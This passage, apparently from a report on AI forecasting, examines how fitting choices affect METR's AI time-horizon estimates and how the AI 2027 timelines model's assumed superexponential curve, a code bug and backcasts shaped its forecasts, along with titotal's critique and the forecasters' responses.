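A variance-based analysis attributes 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome to the growth rate of efficiency. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and interactions between inputs account for the rest. Tadepalli's value for efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, combines one estimate based on the falling price of running AI models with three based on training. The price-based estimate measures the relevant quantity most directly, and using it alone would raise the returns to efficiency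 from 1.07 to about 1.36. But it covers few models and less than two years.

Tadepalli estimates the returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at AI companies. For chess, this crude method gave almost three times the fitted value, and here the two growth rates also cover different periods. An error far smaller than the discrepancy for chess would move the central estimate across the threshold.

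The sensitivity ranking covers only the model's six inputs, which do not include compute for experiments, although Tadepalli calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49% figure therefore depends on the assumption that experiments will not hold research back, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether they will.

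## METR's time horizon: the assumptions inside a fitted trend

Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to AI capability drew on METR's time horizons, and several well-known timeline forecasts rely on them. METR publishes data, code and an error range with its results, so the time horizon is among the best-documented fitted inputs in this field. METR still had to make choices that the data could not settle, and during 2026 its own staff and several outsiders calculated how much those choices matter.

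### From pass or fail to a doubling time

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from a second to about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead, so some of the data used to fit the curve are elicited judgements.

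Each AI model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In the first stage of the analysis, METR fits a curve to each AI model's results separately:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The two fitted constants are *h* and *β*. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, *p* follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that statisticians also use for exam results.

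A model can consistently pass some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against each AI model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. With its original suite of about 170 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days. METR (2026) got the same figure after enlarging the suite, though it kept the old estimates for the earliest AI models.

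*How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that this exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. In response, a METR researcher replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line, and the horizons still grew exponentially. The logistic fit also doesn't use release dates, so it cannot force any particular pattern of growth over time.

The choice of scale matters more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, but Opus 4.5's horizon is roughly double GPT-5's. The METR researcher explained that the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, while raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Steady gains in score therefore become exponential gains in horizon. This is a reasonable way to describe progress if human time is a good measure of difficulty, an assumption others have since tested.

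### The 80% horizon comes from the same curve

Many readers care more about reliable performance, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. It does not measure this separately. Setting *p* to 0.8 in the equation makes (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β* equal to 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, or 70 minutes.

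The whole curve is described by two constants, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. A lead author on METR's original work points out that an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. The same author calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to fit one with many more constants. Estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length.

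### What other reasonable choices do to one result

In March 2026 METR reviewed its analysis after finding a mistake in it. The fitting software had applied regularization, a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such a penalty to avoid fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The review then tried changes that were matters of judgement. Much of the review concerns Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the longest at the time and therefore the most sensitive to how METR fitted the curve.

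The first problem is how the logistic curve handles easy tasks. With a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 12 hours, it predicts that Opus 4.6 fails about 2% of one-minute tasks. A steeper curve might predict one failure in 400, and then even a few real failures on easy tasks would make it fit the data much worse. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its results, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

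Other curves handle easy tasks differently. Across the alternatives METR considered reasonable, the 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AI models did best, and METR's figures imply a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6 under that curve.

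Next, METR dropped the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, since an AI model might have seen them in training. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of work. If so, the drop isn't evidence of cheating, but it still shows that a few of the 228 tasks can change the estimate by almost five hours.

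The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors create a bias at the top of the range. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR overestimated, so an AI model that passes them gets too much credit. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a dataset without noise. This lowered the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is unreliable, as METR stresses, because it extends the trend to noise levels for which there are no data.

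### What the published intervals include

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts at random from its own data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. For Opus 4.6 the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports. (Cotra had by then joined METR.)

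This procedure accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and for variation between attempts, but not for METR's choice of curve or errors in the recorded human times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks of the same kind | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Different success curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
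| Private tasks only | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Only as chance variation between tasks |
| Correction for noise in human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | No |
| Removal of the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower | No, but METR has corrected it |

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty and finds that results from reasonable alternatives generally stay within the intervals. This is a weak test for Opus 4.6, because the top of its interval is more than twelve times the bottom. Most of the alternatives METR tried also lower the horizon, which the interval does not show. When METR combined the private tasks with the correction for noise, the horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of the interval.

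Other defensible changes would raise the horizons. METR ignores the times of people who failed a task, often because they gave up for unrelated reasons. But five hours of work without success is some evidence that a task takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR says that using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise average task lengths by about another 25%. The same METR author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

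### Why the trend is steadier than its points

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, because it shifts all the points equally on a logarithmic scale and the fitted line keeps its slope. METR's data also span a factor of about 10,000 in task length, so a twofold error in one AI model's horizon has little effect on the line. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

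Errors that grow with task length could still bend the trend line. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility without more data. A statistician who works with METR estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have any recorded human times. The long-task end of the trend, which matters most to forecasters, therefore depends most on experts' estimates. METR acknowledges that if those estimates are systematically off, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

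The time a task takes humans could also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models, and found that difficulty rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures, and for some GPT-4-era models they fall outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

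They do not dispute the exponential trend. But leading AI models passed through the flat stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration then may reflect METR's tasks more than a faster gain in ability.

The choice of start date for the trend line also affects forecasts, more than most of the adjustments in METR's review do. Fitting the line to all the leading AI models since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days (about six and a half months), while fitting it to only the more recent ones gives about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to the original plot. The table shows how long after Opus 4.6 the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in each case.

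| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (all tasks) | 24 months | 15 months |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 29 months | 18 months |

Excluding the public tasks delays the date by three to five months, while the choice of start date moves it by nine to eleven months. Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when she forecast the time horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

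### Four growth curves that fit equally well

Both rows of that table assume that growth stays exponential. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026 tested that assumption by fitting both stages at once with four growth curves: METR's exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. Bayesian methods combine the data with a stated prior belief about each constant.

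All four curves fitted about equally well. The average squared error of their predicted probabilities was 0.067 in every case, and they scored almost the same on a test of how well they would predict unseen results. But their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually pass any threshold. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters link to the automation of coding, the two accelerating curves gave an average date of about April 2031, and the exponential gave a date about 1.7 years later.

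A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the alternative curves would probably fit those early years badly. METR had made a similar comparison for its original paper. With data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The objection was reasonable, but when the reanalysis added the older AI models, the four curves again fitted almost equally well, so the longer record did not settle which one to use. None of them fitted the bend in the trend around 2024 well.

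The two sides also disagreed about the 80% horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long. The 80% horizon could therefore mean the task length at which AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or on a task picked at random, where the unusually hard ones lower the success rate. For one recent AI model, the first definition gave a horizon of about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes.

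The reanalysis had assumed that METR's method was close to the first definition. METR's researchers replied that it was closer to the second, because their curve passes through the results of all tasks of a given length, including hard ones. The reanalysis's author accepted this correction. METR's own figure for that AI model was 42 minutes. A separate Bayesian analysis by the statistician who works with METR produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for leading AI models. The statistician suggested that the reanalysis got such short horizons partly because it treated errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty.

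In the example of the 125-year horizon, switching between two definitions that differ by more than tenfold moved the date by only about 0.9 years when growth was accelerating. The choice of growth curve moved it further, and with the curve that levels off, the date may never come.

### An assumed cause behind two fitted trends

None of these curves includes a reason for the growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply one. They start from two fitted trends. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and so has the computing power that OpenAI uses for research and training. They then assume that compute drives the horizon, both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Given steady growth in both, their equations imply

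future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the horizon reaches one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than under the simple trend.

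The two trends alone can't establish the causal link. OpenAI's staff has also grown exponentially, by about 1.6 times a year, and a straight line on the same chart would fit that growth too. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but differ in compute. Within each family, horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. For Qwen, they inferred the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

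This test covers the direct effect of compute on a trained AI model, but not the assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues chose that assumption partly because it keeps the equations simple, and it rules out a software intelligence explosion. When they added human researchers to the equations, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation leaves out AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow much faster than a company's staff. The 2033 forecast therefore assumes an answer to the question about scarce compute that Whitfill and Wu's two estimates left open.

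### Measuring the strongest AI models

By early 2026, leading AI models could pass most of METR's tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". It also had no horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

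On 20 November 2026 METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, goes on to describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

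Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but they also make human times harder to measure. Few people will spend weeks on a timed test, so METR is likely to depend even more on estimates of how long such work takes. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond the current tasks. It could level off again for a range of task lengths, which AI would get through quickly, or it could rise more steeply.

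Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because AI models perceived images poorly. Its software tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the project with no supervision. The author thinks this question has no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involved working back and forth with a person. Forecasters who extend the line to horizons of months or years therefore have to decide for themselves how much supervision a horizon assumes.

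## The AI 2027 timelines model: an assumed growth curve and the dispute over it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model meant to show why such an early date was plausible. Lifland and Jurkovic built the model on METR's time horizons, with help from forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

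The model forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power.

### Two methods and their inputs

The first method, "time horizon extension", starts from METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. The forecaster chooses how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the model calculates how many months of progress it would take to reach it. The model then adds time for making the AI fast and cheap, subtracts the lead that companies' internal AI models have over public ones, and shortens the remaining time to account for AI speeding up AI research.

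| Input | Lifland's value (80% range) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | Fitted by METR |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, from three fitted trends |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Stipulated |
| Shape of growth | 45% exponential, 45% faster, 10% slower | Stipulated |
| Change in each successive doubling time, if not exponential | 10% (no range) | Stipulated |
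| Time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, from price trends |
| Lead of internal AI models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | Judgement |

Only the first of these is a fitted estimate. For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's 7 months for 2019 to 2025, its 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. Later data have supported their choice. METR's updated trend since 2023, which Tadepalli cites, has a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months. The doubling time is therefore the best-supported assumption in the table, yet the table gives it a generous range and gives no range for the 10%, which no data supported.

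Of the inputs, the two forecasters disagreed most about the horizon needed. Lifland thought six months of real work would be enough, but raised this to ten years because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real jobs and its human testers were not the very best. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. These are working times, counting 2,000 hours as a year. Both forecasters' medians for the first method fell in 2027, even though Lifland's requirement was about 80 times longer.

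Lifland trusted the second method, "benchmarks and gaps", more than the first. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR scores both people and AI. The forecaster estimates when AI will match the best human score, then how many months it will take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to close seven further gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

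Price data and METR's trend inform two of the gaps, but most of the others are close to pure judgement. For the feedback gap, Lifland asked the chatbot o3-mini to multiply three ranges he had guessed, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months as "roughly right". The median gaps add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, and their median dates were 2027, 2028 and 2032. All three used the same equations, so the five-year spread in dates comes from their judgements.

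Each forecaster's all-things-considered forecast was later than the model's: 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's account, attributes the extra year in its forecast mainly to the chance that governments intervene or that AI companies stumble or prioritize other products.

### How the 10% sets the date

Under the faster-than-exponential, or *superexponential*, curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then

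months for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − *r^n*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

Here *T* is 4.5 months and *r* is 0.9. Ten doublings take the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, which is almost exactly Jurkovic's requirement. They would take 45 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but take about 29 months when each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before.

As *n* grows, *r^n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *T* ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times within those 45 months. The table shows how the result depends on the reduction. Reaching Lifland's requirement of ten years takes 16.3 doublings.

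| Each doubling takes | Months to Jurkovic's requirement | Months to Lifland's requirement | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 72 | 168 | Never |
| The same time | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

These figures leave out every other part of the model, including AI's help with research. They explain why an 80-fold disagreement about the requirement mattered so little. It changes the result by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than 8 months on the 10% curve. Once a forecaster adopts the superexponential curve, the requirement, which is the most doubtful number in the first table, has little effect, and the result depends mainly on the reduction per doubling.

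In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the model's code and write-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal objected that the forecasters had put about 40% of their probability on this particular curve and had picked 10% without a reason or a range. Many other curves also grow faster than exponentially, so an argument for acceleration in general does not justify choosing this one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland recalled setting the value at 0.9 because it "seems roughly reasonable".

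Lifland gave the reduction a range in an update dated May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. This moved the median of each method by only one month, because a range centred on 10% mostly widens the spread of dates and leaves the middle where it was. The update did not test a different central value. Moving the centre to 5% would add 14 months to Lifland's wait on this curve.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

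The original write-up gave three main reasons to expect acceleration: METR's trend had sped up since 2024, people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, and a superhuman AI might have an infinite horizon. A footnote added that companies had begun releasing AI models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

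In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded that the original reasoning was underdeveloped, but argued that the curve should have been given more than 45% weight. The group no longer relied much on the recent speed-up and now argued mainly from the end point. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches.

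The argument is sound if such an AI is possible and its success rate doesn't sink below 80% on extremely long tasks. But it shows only that growth must speed up at some point, not that growth has already begun to speed up at a horizon of 15 minutes or that the speed-up is a constant 10%. The horizon could grow exponentially for years and exceed that trend only near the end. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but expects a smoother transition.

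*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, and that local measurements cannot distinguish such growth from growth that does reach infinity without strong assumptions about the functional form. It also warns that time horizons can become infinite while other measures of intelligence do not. An infinite horizon on METR's scale would mean that an AI had exceeded what a scale based on human performance can measure, but its abilities could still be improving at an ordinary pace.

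The group's other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and better correction of mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. To see what this implied for the curve, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps before calculating the reduction his estimates implied. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%.

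That is a more careful judgement than the original 10%, though it is still one person's. It is also evidence against the equation, because no single reduction matches both answers. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 64 months if the reduction is 7%, and after 15 months if it is 30%. Lifland concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He looked for a better function that was similarly simple, didn't find one, and kept the old form for the successor model.

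### Why the starting horizon cannot change alone

The formula for the time to reach an infinite horizon, *T* ÷ (1 − *r*), doesn't include the starting horizon. A Reddit user exploited this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035, with 2026 as the most likely year. In titotal's view, this showed that the curve had very strange properties. The change adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the exponential curve but take about 8 months on the superexponential curve.

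The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then an AI with a much shorter horizon must be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. Its next doubling would take 4.5 ÷ 0.9^36 months, or roughly 16 years, and it would take more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon.

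This answers the objection, because the absurd result came from treating two linked inputs as independent. But the write-up listed the inputs in separate rows of a table, with no note that changing one required changing the other. The defence also doesn't address the 45-month figure, which depends on the disputed 10% whatever the starting point.

### Many curves through the same points

Fitting the model to data would not have settled which curve to use. When titotal fitted the superexponential equation to METR's data, the best fit had a first doubling time of about 4.6 months, with each doubling taking 8.38% less time than the one before. A second curve, which has three constants and in which growth speeds up more gently, fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

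The fitted reduction of 8.38% is close to the 10% that the forecasters had assumed. If they had run this fit themselves, they could have presented nearly the same curve as a fitted estimate with an error range. Its forecast for 2030 would have been no more trustworthy, because the weak point was the equation.

To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The table gives the date when each curve meets the two forecasters' requirements.

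| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The first method with Jurkovic's central inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

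The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been "very at home on our own blog". But titotal thought there were too few data points to justify anything more complex than METR's plain exponential, while the project's forecasters thought a simple model leaves out effects they would then have to add by intuition anyway.

The mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder, but the newer data still don't show whether the model's exponential or superexponential curve fits better. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten months after the simulation's starting date and has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With any help from AI left out, the model's central exponential curve gives 70 minutes for that date and its superexponential curve gives 78, a difference far too small for METR's method to detect. By April 2027 the two curves would reach about 10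 and 38 hours, a difference that would be easier to detect if METR's tasks can still measure horizons that long.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI 2027 authors, estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as they predicted in the scenario. That is respectable for a scenario of this kind, but it is weak evidence for the superexponential curve because most of the predicted acceleration was still to come.

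### A backcast that exposed a bug

A *backcast* runs a forecasting model in reverse to see whether it reproduces the past. It requires no new data and no agreement about the future. titotal used one to examine the part of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. This part applies to every growth curve, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate in calendar time. Removing it from Lifland's version of the second method delayed the median date by four years.

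The model assigns AI a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. It starts at about 1.1 and rises to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. In the published code, once AI has covered a fraction *f* of the distance, the multiplier is

1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^*f*

For past dates, *f* is negative. Going back 5% of the distance pushes the multiplier below 1, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. When titotal ran the calculation back to 2022, the multiplier was about 0.6. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

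Lifland had meant to write something else. He wanted the *gain* from AI to grow by a constant factor, which gives

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^*f*

The multiplier in this version never falls below 1. It is 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, compared with 3.06 in the published code. Correcting the mistake moved the first method's median back by about nine months.

The other backcast compared the model's past time horizons with METR's measurements. The bug made the exponential curve look passable and the superexponential curve look poor, and fixing it reversed this. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-3, from mid-2020, is 2 seconds. By a rough calculation that assumes no help from AI, the superexponential curve gives about 4 seconds for that date, and an exponential with 4.5-month doublings gives 0.14 seconds. The bug had falsely slowed the model's past progress, which hid how badly the faster exponential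 fitted the early years.

The AI Futures Project admitted that the superexponential curve's good fit was largely luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. It also argued against giving backcasts too much weight, because METR's early points come from a different set of very short tasks, the whole record is one noisy trend, and a trend can change. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he was conflicted about tuning the curve to past data. It felt a bit like cheating to him because his reasons for expecting acceleration have little to do with those data.

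Some of that caution is fair. An exponential at the recent pace should miss the early points if progress really did speed up in 2024, and a good backcast can't distinguish between curves that have the same past values. But a multiplier below 1 is impossible by the model's own definition, regardless of how reliable METR's data are. Backcasting is most useful for catching such errors. Here it would have caught an error that shifted the forecast by nine months, and would have done so before anyone outside the group saw the forecast.

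### A fit and a graph that were not part of the model

Two of titotal's complaints concern where readers would have thought a result came from. One is about RE-Bench, where Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the best AI scores over time and found that AI would match the best human score of 1.5 in 2026. They had to assume where the curve levels off, and chose a score of about 2.0. They reported that changing this ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only around half a year. But as titotal observed, every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was barely above the scores AI had already achieved.

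None of this affected the forecast, because the simulation didn't use the fit. It used date ranges the forecasters set themselves: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. At first titotal said the write-up left these ranges out, but then found them in a table in the RE-Bench section, apologised and withdrew the accusation of falsehood. The remaining complaint was that the write-up implied the simulation used the fit.

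*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* preserves the early wording, which gives some support to both sides. The forecasters' ranges appear under their own heading and differ from each other, so they can't all be the output of one fit. But the only explanation beside them is that the fit probably overestimates the pace of progress. That is a reason to expect a later date, yet Jurkovic's range leans earlier. The forecasters later added a sentence saying that the fit only informed their ranges. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, blamed time pressure for it, and dropped it from the successor model.

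The other complaint is about a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed a steeply rising curve through METR's data. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. Lifland had drawn the curve as a rough illustration of the story, without using the model to produce it. But Scott Alexander, one of the story's authors, called it AI 2027's prediction, and Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, cited a new METR result as consistent with it, while warning that it was far too early to tell.

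Months later the AI Futures Project discovered that the curve wasn't the one Lifland had intended, because the code applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. It apologised and added curves from the actual model to the graph. It also pointed out that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central one, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if the graph had shown the model's real output. That is a fair defence against the suspicion that the graph exaggerated the evidence, but readers who wanted to check the model against new data were still looking at the wrong curve.

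### A flawed model or none

The sharpest disagreement was about whether anyone should use such a model. In titotal's field, people expect a model to have strong conceptual support or a record of matching data before they act on it, and this one had neither. Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model. The critique contains no rival forecast; in it, titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

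The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid acting on some view of AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on what the world will look like afterwards, even if they never put a number on it. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't tell them how to plan, because spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years leads to very different plans from giving some weight to what AI companies' own researchers expect. The group preferred combining a model with "vibes" to relying on vibes alone. Publishing the model also let others find its mistakes.

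The group has the stronger argument about its own use of the model, since its forecasters knew which numbers they had guessed and adjusted the output accordingly. But until December 2025, the write-up that website readers saw had no general statement that the forecast depended heavily on intuition. It now begins with a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In the AXRP interview, Lifland said this dependence is unavoidable until forecasters can agree on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would count as automating coding.

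Clearer labels would have fully resolved several complaints. The forecasters could have noted beside the RE-Bench fit that the simulation did not use it, captioned the graph as an illustration, and added "before AI speeds up research" after "exponential". Each change would have taken one line, and the forecasters have since added notes to this effect. Labelling the 10% as a guess would have helped less. Readers would have known to distrust the curve, but not that it makes the horizon infinite within four years, or that another curve fits equally well without doing so.

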